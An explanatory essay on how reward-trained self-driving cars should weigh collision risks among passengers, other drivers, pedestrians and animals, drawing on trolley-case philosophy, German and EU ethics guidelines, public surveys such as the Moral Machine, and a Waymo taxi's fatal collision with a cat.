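# Self-driving cars trained by reward: weighing collisions with vehicles against harm to pedestrians and animals

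## When avoiding one collision means risking another

Engineers write some of a self-driving car's software as explicit instructions and train the rest. One training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one and, over many trials, comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. If it subtracts points for hitting other vehicles but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and dogs, nothing in the training discourages the car from hitting them. Someone therefore has to decide which harms the reward function counts and how heavily, and this is hardest when protecting one party endangers another.

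In this example, the "own car" is the one whose behaviour is in question (technical papers call it the ego vehicle), and it carries one passenger. A pedestrian steps out in front of it while a car with two people inside is in the next lane. The own car can brake in its lane or swerve, and the chances of death are as follows.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.01 |
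| Each of the two people in the other car | 0 | 0.03 |
| Passenger of the own car | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths | 0.10 | 0.08 |

These numbers are invented, and no real car would have such exact ones. Expected deaths are an average over many repetitions. In a thousand such encounters, braking would kill about a hundred people, all of them pedestrians. Swerving would kill about eighty: ten pedestrians, ten passengers in the swerving car, and sixty people travelling in the next lane. Swerving saves lives on average, but it endangers three people whom braking would not, and arithmetic can't determine whether that is a good trade.

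### Forced choices and everyday risk

Most popular discussion starts from a starker case, such as the tunnel problem, which the philosopher Jason Millar set out in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, just short of a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can continue and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He argued that in many such cases the person in the car should decide, not the designer, because the choice resembles an end-of-life decision, and doctors do not impose those on their patients. He conceded that asking users about every conceivable crash would be unworkable, and wanted their input only where the stakes were high enough.

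The medical analogy is weak in one respect, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas the passenger would be deciding about the child's as well. The passenger also could not simply take over at the critical moment. *The Tunnel Problem*, a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, points out that there may be no time to react, so whoever decides must do so in advance. In a Robohub reader poll on the case, reported in *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die*, 64% said the car should drive straight on. The poll is poor evidence of what the public thinks, because it had only slightly more than 110 respondents, 93 of them men, who chose to answer it on a website about robots.

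The tunnel problem is what philosophers call a trolley case, named after an older puzzle about a runaway tram. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) gives such cases four features: there are two available actions, the consequences of each are known, each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and no action can satisfy everyone's interests. The pedestrian case above has all of these except the second, because nobody can tell beforehand who, if anyone, will die.

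Cars may rarely face a true forced choice. Keeling reports an argument by another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a trolley case, while a car moving fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Keeling grants the point for the sake of argument but still defends the use of trolley cases. He notes that ideal gases don't exist either, yet the ideal gas law describes much of how real gases behave. Similarly, an imaginary case without distracting details may show which features of an action matter morally, and those features can occur in ordinary traffic.

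Most of these decisions arise in ordinary traffic. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists several, including the car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian, and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Each carries a small chance of a crash. Human drivers make these choices by habit, and one driver's habits make little difference overall. But when engineers write the choices into software that runs in a great many cars, a slight imbalance in who bears the risk changes who gets hurt. Speed is the clearest example. Himmelreich points out in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that any car going faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs into the road at the last second. Walking pace is too slow to be useful, so every choice of speed trades some safety for some mobility.

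A car's position in its lane can shift risk from one person to another. Goodall describes a patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To reduce overall danger, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less harm. On almost every trip nothing happens, and no one faces a dilemma. Over millions of miles, though, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to take on the added risk.

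Recent simulations provide evidence of this effect. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested a motion planner (a program that works out the car's path a few moments ahead) in 683 simulated traffic scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. They compared minimizing the risk to the self-driving car, minimizing the risk to everyone else, and minimizing the average of the two. In one left turn at a junction, the planner that considered only its own car turned before another vehicle arrived, while the averaging planner stopped and let the vehicle pass. Across the scenarios, averaging raised the self-driving car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with considering only that car, and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimizing only other people's risk led to the highest total risk because it raised the self-driving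 car's risk so much.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the self-driving car. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain those road users were about where the car would go next. The experiment does support the more modest claim that merging and turning can shift a noticeable amount of risk from one party to another, even without an emergency.

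These decisions require a way to compare harms that may never happen, usually by defining risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm. In an example from Goodall, a car calculates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Suppose that staying in the lane means hitting her whenever she runs out, and that changing lanes means a crash whenever the blind spot is occupied. The chance of a collision is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, if the car stays and 0.02 if it changes lanes. Changing lanes is less risky unless the crash with the hidden vehicle would be more than about thirty times as bad as hitting the pedestrian. Sensors can supply the probabilities but not the exchange rate between the harms, meaning how much of one equals one unit of the other.

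A table that Goodall reproduces from a Google patent shows how much can depend on these rates. A car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and the software must decide whether to move into the left lane to see better. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the view from a camera in its current position has a magnitude of only 10 but a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. The penalties for all the collisions and losses of information in the table add up to 8, while spoiling a planned right turn has a penalty of 50. The missed turn therefore outweighs every crash in the table combined. That may be sensible given how unlikely the crashes are, but it isn't obvious until the penalties are added up. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only illustrations and may not be those of any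 working system.

### How a car learns from reward

The patent's table shows how much each harm counts against the others. These weights are harder to find in a program trained by reinforcement learning, and the basic concepts of the method help in finding them. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) explains those concepts, then tests a driving program among simulated cars and injured cats.

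The *state* is the program's representation of the situation at a given moment. It contains the car's lane, the distance to the nearest vehicle in each lane and, if the designers included it, the pedestrian's position. An *action* is a move the car can make, such as braking, going straight on or steering into the next lane. The *reward* is the number the program receives after an action, perhaps a small positive one for making progress and a large negative one for a crash. A *policy* is the learned rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for each state.

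Training aims to maximize total reward over time, and the *discount factor*, γ, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. If γ is 0.9, a penalty of 100 for a crash ten steps ahead counts as about 35 now. If γ is 0.5, it counts as about 0.1, and the car would have almost no reason to start braking early.

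The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. SARSA, the method Wu and Lin use, corrects that estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action the program takes there. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α determines how much of that error one experience corrects.

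In the pedestrian case, suppose that the reward function only subtracts 100 for a collision with another vehicle. All estimates start at 0, and α is 0.1. On one trial, the self-driving car swerves and hits the car beside it. The collision ends the trial, so there is no later state to include in the update, and the estimate for swerving drops from 0 to 0.1 × (−100) = −10. On the next trial, the car brakes and kills the pedestrian. The reward and the error are both 0, so the estimate for braking stays at 0. After enough trials, the program will brake nearly every time, and it would do the same if the pedestrian's chance of death were 0.99 instead of 0.10.

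The update can change an estimate only through the reward r or the estimates for later states, which also come from rewards. An outcome that affects neither has no effect on what the program learns. The car will avoid such an outcome only if the manoeuvres that earn the most reward happen to avoid it.

A reward function with a gap of this kind is an incomplete reward. Wu and Lin's is deliberately incomplete, since it penalizes collisions with cars but gives the cats no value. Such a gap can be hard to see by watching the car. Someone who believes that a car should stay in its lane and not drag bystanders into danger would approve when the trained car braked for the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian's life played no part in the training.

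Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to trolley cases because they present one decision with known results. A self-driving car makes a long sequence of decisions with incomplete information about the street, and each affects the situation in which it makes the next. To teach a car what to do at the tunnel, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or perhaps thousands of similar situations and specify beforehand which outcome was right. Learning of this sort also takes many mistakes, which nobody proposes to let a car make with pedestrians. Roff mentions a Carnegie Mellon University team that let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate.

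Roff requires someone to specify what is right before training begins. That specification is the reward function, and a person has to choose its numbers, so the moral question remains even though Roff is surely right that the tunnel problem misrepresents what goes on inside the car. Keeling similarly argues that in decisions under risk generally, a program can multiply probabilities by values only after someone has specified the values. If a car learns all its driving from one reward function, the same numbers shape both emergency swerves and everyday following distance, so a mistake in them will affect ordinary driving as well as rare disasters.

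That leaves three questions. First, how should we weigh the harms to decide whether lowering the pedestrian's chance of death by 0.09 is worth raising it by 0.03 for each person in the next lane and by 0.01 for the passenger? Would the answer change if a dog had run out instead? Second, how do we build that weighing into the car, through the reward function or some other way? Third, how can anyone check the result, given that the car may brake whether or not its training counted harm to the pedestrian?

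## How much each person's safety should count

If the own car brakes, one person faces a 0.10 chance of death. If it swerves, four people face chances of death that add up to 0.08. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) asks whether cars should always put their owners first, minimize harm, or follow some other principle. Other principles include never trading one person against another, giving pedestrians extra protection, and simply obeying traffic law. The table applies these five principles to the pedestrian case and to a variant in which the other car holds three people, each with the same 0.03 chance of dying if the own car swerves.

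| Position | Two people in the other car | Three people in the other car |
|---|---|---|
| Least total expected deaths | Swerve (0.08 against 0.10) | Brake (0.10 against 0.11) |
| Own passenger first | Brake (0 against 0.01) | Brake (0 against 0.01) |
| No trading of persons | Brake | Brake |
| Extra protection: pedestrian's risk counts double | Swerve (0.09 against 0.20) | Swerve (0.12 against 0.20) |
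| Traffic law and duty of care | Brake | Brake |

The lower sum comes first in each pair. Doubling the pedestrian's risk is only an illustration, because the position doesn't fix a number.

### Five positions on one swerve

Choosing the lowest total is the utilitarian position, which counts every death equally and considers nothing else. Keeling attributes this position to a paper by de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who write that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, though a main goal need not be the only thing that matters. In practice, the right choice on this view depends on facts the car may not have. Swerving would be the wrong choice if the other car held a third person, such as a child asleep on the back seat whom the cameras can't see.

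Keeling objects that harm is not all that matters. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. Minimizing total harm requires ramming the motorcyclist, which Keeling thinks is too much to demand. He concludes that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. This distinction helps less with the pedestrian who steps out, because the self-driving car is itself the danger whatever it does, and if it brakes and still hits the pedestrian, it has killed someone. Philippa Foot's original trolley driver, whom Keeling also discusses, must likewise steer into one workman or five, and most people think he may choose the one.

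A car that gives its own passenger strict priority brakes, and it spares the people in the next lane only by coincidence. If that lane were empty, the car would still brake and leave the pedestrian with a risk of 0.10, even though swerving would leave the pedestrian and the passenger with a risk of 0.01 each. A milder version gives the passenger's risk extra weight without making it decisive. In the original case, the passenger's risk would have to count more than three times as much as anyone else's for braking to be the better choice. Keeling suggests that some priority may be justified because a manufacturer may have an obligation to protect its passengers. Bus companies have such obligations too, yet few people would let a bus driver run someone down to spare the passengers a one-in-a-hundred risk. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm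 (2023) reproduces a 2016 Business Insider headline that attributed a plan to prioritize passengers to Mercedes, but a headline is weak evidence of what a company does.

*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the official report of the German Ethics Commission, sets out twenty rules. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. The Commission follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, for example by shooting down a hijacked airliner. By that reasoning, a self-driving car may not endanger two people who were safe in order to save a third.

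Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. The Commission considers this consistent because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. One of its members makes the same point in an interview in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, saying that the people in the airliner can be identified, whereas the software reduces casualties without singling anyone out.

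The Commission adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. This condition is hard to meet. A general rule of swerving benefits someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people in the pedestrian case, because it lowers her chance of death from 0.025 to 0.02, but it does not benefit someone who drives everywhere. Someone who is always either the pedestrian or one of the people in the other car benefits only if she expects to be the pedestrian in more than a quarter of such encounters. The Commission also failed to agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the only aim left is to save as many as possible.

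Rule 9 ends with the principle that those who generate the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This supports swerving to spare the pedestrian if the pedestrian counts as uninvolved and the people driving in the next lane do not. But a pedestrian who walks into the road is arguably taking part in traffic, and the people in the next lane had nothing to do with this emergency. The Commission also holds that people have no duty to sacrifice themselves for others. These two principles conflict in the tunnel problem, because the car must either drive on and sacrifice the child or steer into the wall and sacrifice the passenger.

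In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European Commission's expert group (2020) bases extra protection on vulnerability instead. It proposes comparing each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of the harm, governments may require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce the danger, for example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room even when that disadvantages other people. Total harm to any other group must not rise above its current level. The experts deny that this values a cyclist's safety above a driver's, and describe it as correcting an inequality that human driving has partly caused. An engineer who builds the correction into a reward function may still penalize harm to cyclists more heavily.

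Traffic law and duty of care offer a way to avoid comparing people. To protect the pedestrian, the self-driving car must keep to a safe speed, keep a proper lookout and brake hard. It must also stay out of the space occupied by people in the next lane. Two of the German rules come close to this view. Rule 5 requires defensive, anticipatory driving to keep critical situations from arising. According to Rule 8, no one can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. The Ethics Commission notes that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not always culpable, and it doubts that programmers can turn such after-the-fact judgements into general instructions.

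Traffic law can't settle every driving decision, though. A speed limit allows a wide range of speeds below it, and obeying a rule is sometimes more dangerous than breaking it. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* treats traffic rules as a means to safety and gives the example of a car that mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. For such cases, it suggests changing the rule, handing the decision to a human, or letting the car break the rule if it can explain why and a court can review the explanation. It does not accept comfort or efficiency as a reason to break a rule.

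### Risk that design moves from one person to another

A bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a car, protects the car and the people inside but does extra damage to any pedestrian it hits. Over thousands of crashes, bull bars shift deaths and injuries from people inside cars to people outside them. This happens even though nobody who fits one decides that a particular pedestrian should die, and after a single crash it may be impossible to tell whether the victim would have lived without it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare this with self-driving cars, whose small design choices can also shift risk between occupants and pedestrians over many crashes.

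Choosing how hard a car brakes is partly a choice about how much each person's safety should count. Suppose the makers of ten million cars set them to brake a little more gently when a pedestrian might step out. In this invented example, the change saves ten occupants a year who would have died when their cars were hit from behind, but it kills fifteen more pedestrians. For each car, the difference is one or two deaths in a million years of driving, so no owner would notice it and no investigator could find it in the record of one crash. The simulated left turns that Tolksdorf and colleagues studied show the same kind of shift on a scale small enough to measure.

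The comparison is limited because a bull bar makes pedestrians worse off, while good driving software might make everybody safer than they are with human drivers and still give most of the improvement to the people inside the car. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that the German code opens with the aim of improving safety for all road users. A car could meet that aim while giving pedestrians very little of the gain, and judging whether they had a complaint would require adopting one of the five positions.

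### What people approve of and what they would buy

The same three researchers had already asked the public whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, run between June and November 2015, with samples totaling 1,928 people, each paid 25 cents. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked for the most moral way to program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it saved one pedestrian and rose with the number saved.

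In two surveys, people were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of it morally. In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some versions a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the middle of the moral scale, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy.

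The last two surveys asked about regulation. In one, of 376 people, average support for legally requiring these sacrifices stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the other, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would benefit if all cars minimized casualties, but each buyer is better off with a car that doesn't. They add that a law might lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that are safer than human drivers in other respects.

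That warning depends on how well slider ratings predict purchases. The respondents had just imagined a car killing them, sometimes along with a relative, and even the self-protective car got a median rating of only 50. A real buyer would face something closer to the passenger's 0.01 in the pedestrian case, in an encounter that might never happen, and the surveys left out that uncertainty. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, and the survey researchers warned that attitudes so early in a public debate might not last. The gap between approving and buying is more reliable than the exact figures, since it appeared under several wordings.

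People driving a virtual car also generally spared as many of the human figures as possible in a study by Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*. The simulated dilemmas included one that involved self-sacrifice.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports by far the largest survey, which collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident, for instance after its brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups, each with one to five members, should die. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, most of which focused on the number of characters or one personal feature such as age, sex, fitness or social status. The program also randomly varied whether one group was inside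 the car, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and who would die if the car stayed on course.

The researchers calculated how much each feature raised a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other features. The strongest preferences between people were for saving more lives and for saving the young. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so about three in four visitors saved the young when the choice was simply between a young group and an old one. Visitors had a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people crossing legally. Each of these two preferences was about equally strong across the three clusters into which the researchers sorted 130 countries. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

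The weak preference for pedestrians in the Moral Machine seems inconsistent with the earlier survey, in which 23% approved of sacrificing one passenger for one pedestrian. Differences in method may explain this. The samples differed, and the Moral Machine averaged over groups of many sizes, while the earlier survey described a single passenger and a single pedestrian. Even so, a designer who used public opinion to set the relative value of a pedestrian and a passenger would get different answers from the two studies.

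### Whether a majority can settle the weights

Awad and colleagues argue for asking the public because, even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve these dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused the cars. Others go further and propose aggregating the Moral Machine answers and programming cars accordingly, as Basl and Behrends (2020) describe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*.

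The trouble with the proposal is that visitors to the website also tended to save women before men, athletes before overweight people and executives before homeless people. These preferences were weaker than the one for saving more lives, but they were clear. If a majority is enough to justify a weight, it justifies a lower penalty for killing a homeless person than for killing an executive. Someone could discard the offensive preferences and keep the rest, but then the justification would come from the reasons for discarding them, not from the majority. Awad and colleagues do not claim that public preference should be the main basis for judging policy, but they warn that a government that denies children special status will have to explain itself when a car kills one.

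It is also unclear which of the majority's views should count. In the 2015 surveys, people approved of cars that minimize casualties but preferred not to buy one and opposed a law requiring them. Another weakness of the Moral Machine is that its visitors chose to take part and, as the researchers acknowledge, probably resemble the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars. They also knew for certain who would die, so they never had to say how much extra risk three people should bear to reduce one pedestrian's risk by 0.09.

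Nyholm reports that the philosopher John Harris objects to the whole approach. Harris argues that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons, and that cars should never be in a position to punish people by condemning them to death. The second objection applies directly to the preference against jaywalkers, because crossing on a red light is a minor offence and a car that gave the offender's life less weight would attach an enormous penalty to it.

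Keeling agrees with Himmelreich that the values in a car's software need broad acceptance, but he denies that acceptance is sufficient, because a society can agree on immoral principles. His view seems right. A manufacturer can therefore use surveys to learn which weightings people will reject, but not to show that the weightings they accept are fair to the pedestrian.

### Whether trolley cases mislead

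All these surveys rely on trolley cases, which some philosophers think are misleading about driving, however many people answer them. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the cases leave out who is responsible for the danger and whether anyone has special obligations to the people involved. They also argued that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. In 2018 Himmelreich added that trolley cases suggest explicit rules, whereas engineers now rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no such rules.

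Keeling replies that leaving out responsibility does not make the other features of a case irrelevant. If a trolley case shows that it matters whether the car kills someone or lets someone die, then this also matters in real traffic, along with other factors. On risk, he repeats that someone must specify the values first. He concedes more on neural networks, agreeing that nobody should load trolley verdicts into a car as instructions, partly because a real car is rarely certain how many people are involved or what their chances are. He wants the cases to help philosophers and engineers work out what makes an action right, so that they can take it into account when they design the car.

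This is a good answer to anyone who thinks trolley cases are irrelevant, but it is less convincing about risk. The German Commission allows software to lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will die, but forbids sacrificing one person to save others once the victims are known. If that is correct, not knowing who the victim will be matters morally in itself. A case in which every outcome is known in advance can't show this, because it leaves out the uncertainty. Keeling could include the victim's anonymity in his description of an outcome, but he would have learned that it matters by thinking about risk.

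Trolley cases also don't provide the numbers a reward function requires. The case of the skidding motorcyclist may persuade someone that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but it doesn't show whether doing harm is twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

The two sides no longer disagree much. Basl and Behrends argue that critics who call trolley cases unrealistic must also identify the difference that prevents us from drawing conclusions about real crashes from them. Nyholm now thinks comparing the two is almost bound to be useful, since even listing the differences clarifies what matters in a real crash.

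### How official tests would apply

The first recommendation in the European expert group's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* is that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or vehicle passengers, should face more risk from automated cars than from conventional ones. Every new model or software update must meet this standard separately, and cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for extra injuries. Suppose that human drivers always brake in encounters like the pedestrian case. Software that always swerved would then kill seventy people in vehicles per thousand encounters, while human drivers would kill no one in vehicles. The software could meet the standard only by saving at least as many vehicle passengers in other situations. The German condition is stricter because it requires a benefit to each individual, and a gain for passengers as a group may leave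 some of them worse off.

The experts see no need for separate crash rules. They would let a car's behaviour in a dilemma emerge from the principles that distribute risk in ordinary driving, which suits a car that learns all its driving from one reward function. Checking the result is harder because fatal crashes are so rare, and automated cars so few, that the experts think conclusive figures on deaths and injuries could take decades. They want manufacturers to monitor near-collisions and sudden braking as well.

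Germany addressed part of this debate in its Autonomous Driving Act, which became law in the summer of 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, says the Act took the lead worldwide and traces it to the Ethics Commission's work, but describes its treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles*, an overview from the German research institute bidt, reports that existing laws and guidelines call for protecting third parties and vulnerable road users and prohibit decisions based on personal characteristics.

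The European experts would let a car slow down and leave more room near young children, because children move less predictably than adults. This treats people differently by age, which the German rule forbids when a crash is unavoidable. The practice is compatible with the rule if the car uses age only to predict what a person will do next, and never to decide how much that person's death counts.

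## How much an animal's safety should count

There may be three reasons for a self-driving car to avoid a dog that runs out in front of it. The dog can suffer and has a life to lose. Its owner would lose a companion and might face a vet's bill. People may also get hurt if the car hits the dog or dodges it badly.

Some people think animals have no moral standing, meaning that nothing done to an animal matters for the animal's own sake. They can still care about the owner's loss and the danger to people, but those reasons apply to some animals much more than others. A deer is heavy enough to hurt the people in the car, and a pet cat has an owner, but a raccoon has no owner and does little damage. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a raccoon in Texas after slowing to yield to it, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the US road-safety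 agency. The report gives the car's speed as 49 mph. If only people matter, slowing down for the raccoon had little benefit other than limiting damage to the car.

Road-safety advice is mostly about the danger to people. Safety organizations usually tell drivers to brake firmly for a deer and stay in their lane, because a car that swerves may hit a tree or an oncoming vehicle, which can be worse for the people inside than hitting the deer.

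The law on what a driver must do after hitting an animal gives more attention to owners. In Great Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver who injures a dog, horse, donkey, mule, cow, sheep, pig or goat to stop and give their details to anyone with good reason to ask, or else report the accident to the police. The list leaves out cats and deer, though a cat presumably suffers as much as a dog when hit by a car. New York's law includes cats, and it requires the driver to look for the owner or a police officer and to take reasonable steps to get the animal help. This last duty makes most sense if the animal's suffering matters in itself.

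### Putting people first

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives people priority over animals. Under its Rule 7, when a dangerous situation is unavoidable, the software must accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. The Commission also argues that people have a duty to protect animals from harm because animals are sentient, even though they can't have the same status as humans. If nobody will be injured, protecting "highly developed" animals should come before avoiding ordinary property damage whose cost can be calculated. A car should therefore scrape a fence to spare a dog if the people inside will be unharmed. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that the Commission's guidelines are non-binding recommendations to industry.

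The Commission never defines "highly developed animal". The term surely includes dogs and excludes insects, but an engineer would also need to know whether it covers hedgehogs, pigeons and frogs.

The Commission has doubts about fixed rankings. It points out that damaging property can hurt people, as when a crash spills oil from a road tanker or cuts off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because a plausible rule that engineers can implement now seemed better than a perfect one that they can't. Large animals raise a similar difficulty because hitting a horse may injure the car's passengers.

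A more serious problem is that a car can almost never rule out injury to people. Braking hard for a dog slightly raises the chance that someone behind will run into the car. Read literally, the rule would forbid almost any manoeuvre to save an animal in traffic. The Commission presumably meant that negligible risks don't count, but then someone has to decide how large a risk the car may ignore.

### The weight at which the car should swerve

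Another approach is to count a dog's death as some fraction of a person's. Call that fraction w, and put the dog in the pedestrian's place with all the probabilities unchanged. Swerving lowers the dog's chance of death from 0.10 to 0.01. It also adds 0.03 for each of the two people in the next lane and 0.01 for the passenger, or 0.07 expected human deaths in all. Swerving is therefore right only if

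0.09 × w > 0.07, which means w > 0.78.

At that weight, the deaths of nine dogs would be as bad as the deaths of seven people. Very few people believe that, so the car should not swerve. But the required weight falls quickly when saving the dog endangers fewer people. The table adds a swerve into an empty lane and two cases in which the car stays in its lane and brakes harder, which halves the dog's chance of death to 0.05. The extra risks from braking are invented, like the other numbers.

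| Way of saving the dog | Fall in the dog's chance of death | Expected human deaths added | Weight above which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, two people in the next lane | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Swerve, next lane empty | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Brake harder, another car close behind | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Brake harder, nobody near | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

Suppose one person thinks a human life is worth ten dogs' lives and another thinks it is worth four hundred. They would still program the car identically in all four cases, to always brake harder and never swerve. Someone who gives the dog no weight would disagree with both about braking. So for much of ordinary driving, giving animals some weight in the reward function matters more than getting that weight exactly right.

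The usual objection to weights is that enough dogs can outweigh a person. If w is 0.01, saving two hundred dogs justifies one human death, which the German Commission would reject. But ignoring negligible risks has a similar result. Suppose the Commission allowed harder braking when nobody is near because a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone is too small to count. Over ten million such encounters, the cars would save about 500,000 dogs and kill about ten people. Anyone who insists that no number of dogs can justify a human death has to forbid even that braking, a rule hardly any driver follows.

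### Where a weight could come from

Visitors to the Moral Machine website also had to choose between people and pets, and their preference for saving people was the strongest in the experiment. Humans were roughly 60 percentage points more likely to survive than animals. When the choice was simply between people and pets, about four in five visitors saved the people.

That supports putting people ahead of animals but gives almost no evidence of how far ahead. Because the deaths were certain, someone who values a dog at nine-tenths of a person would save the person just as readily as someone who values it at a thousandth. Researchers could learn more about how much weight people give animals by asking them to decide the braking cases in the table.

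Public opinion also can't settle whether most people underrate animals. The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species. His view still allows a dog's death to count for less than a person's, because he thinks death can be worse for someone with plans for the future. But it does suggest giving pain and death separate weights. A count of deaths would leave out a dog that survives with a broken hip, though the dog may suffer as much as an injured person would.

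In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse (2023) complain that AI ethics has largely ignored the question. They found that seven of more than 200 papers and books on AI, its ethics and its alignment with human values discussed animals, as did one of 72 statements of AI ethics principles, the Serbian government's. The welfare of still-hypothetical conscious machines came up far more often. In *AI ethics*, they call for philosophical and technical research on how AI affects animals. According to Robophilosophy's *AI Ethics and Animals*, Oliver Bendel began such work several years earlier and proposes a discipline of "animal-machine interaction".

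Their counts show that writers on AI neglect animals, but they don't prove that engineers do. Leaving animals out of a car's reward gives them a weight of zero, as Wu and Lin did on purpose with their simulated cats. Hardly anyone would defend zero, the only weight that rules out braking harder for the dog even on an empty road.

### Animals hit by robotaxis

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo taxi killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a market in San Francisco's Mission District. In its first statement, Waymo said that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). The company offered its sympathies and promised a donation to an animal rights organization.

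Security footage contradicted part of that account. Mission Local reported that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds before it drove off. A woman crouched by the front tyre and tried to coax him out, and the car left within seconds of her backing away. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025), submitted that November, is closer to the footage than to the first statement. It describes the cat sitting partly under the front right corner while passengers boarded, then moving farther under the car after a pedestrian reached for him. The car then pulled out, and its right rear tyre hit him. Waymo later said it had left the woman out of its first statement because it didn't want to suggest that she was at fault. That doesn't explain why Waymo said the cat had darted under a departing car.

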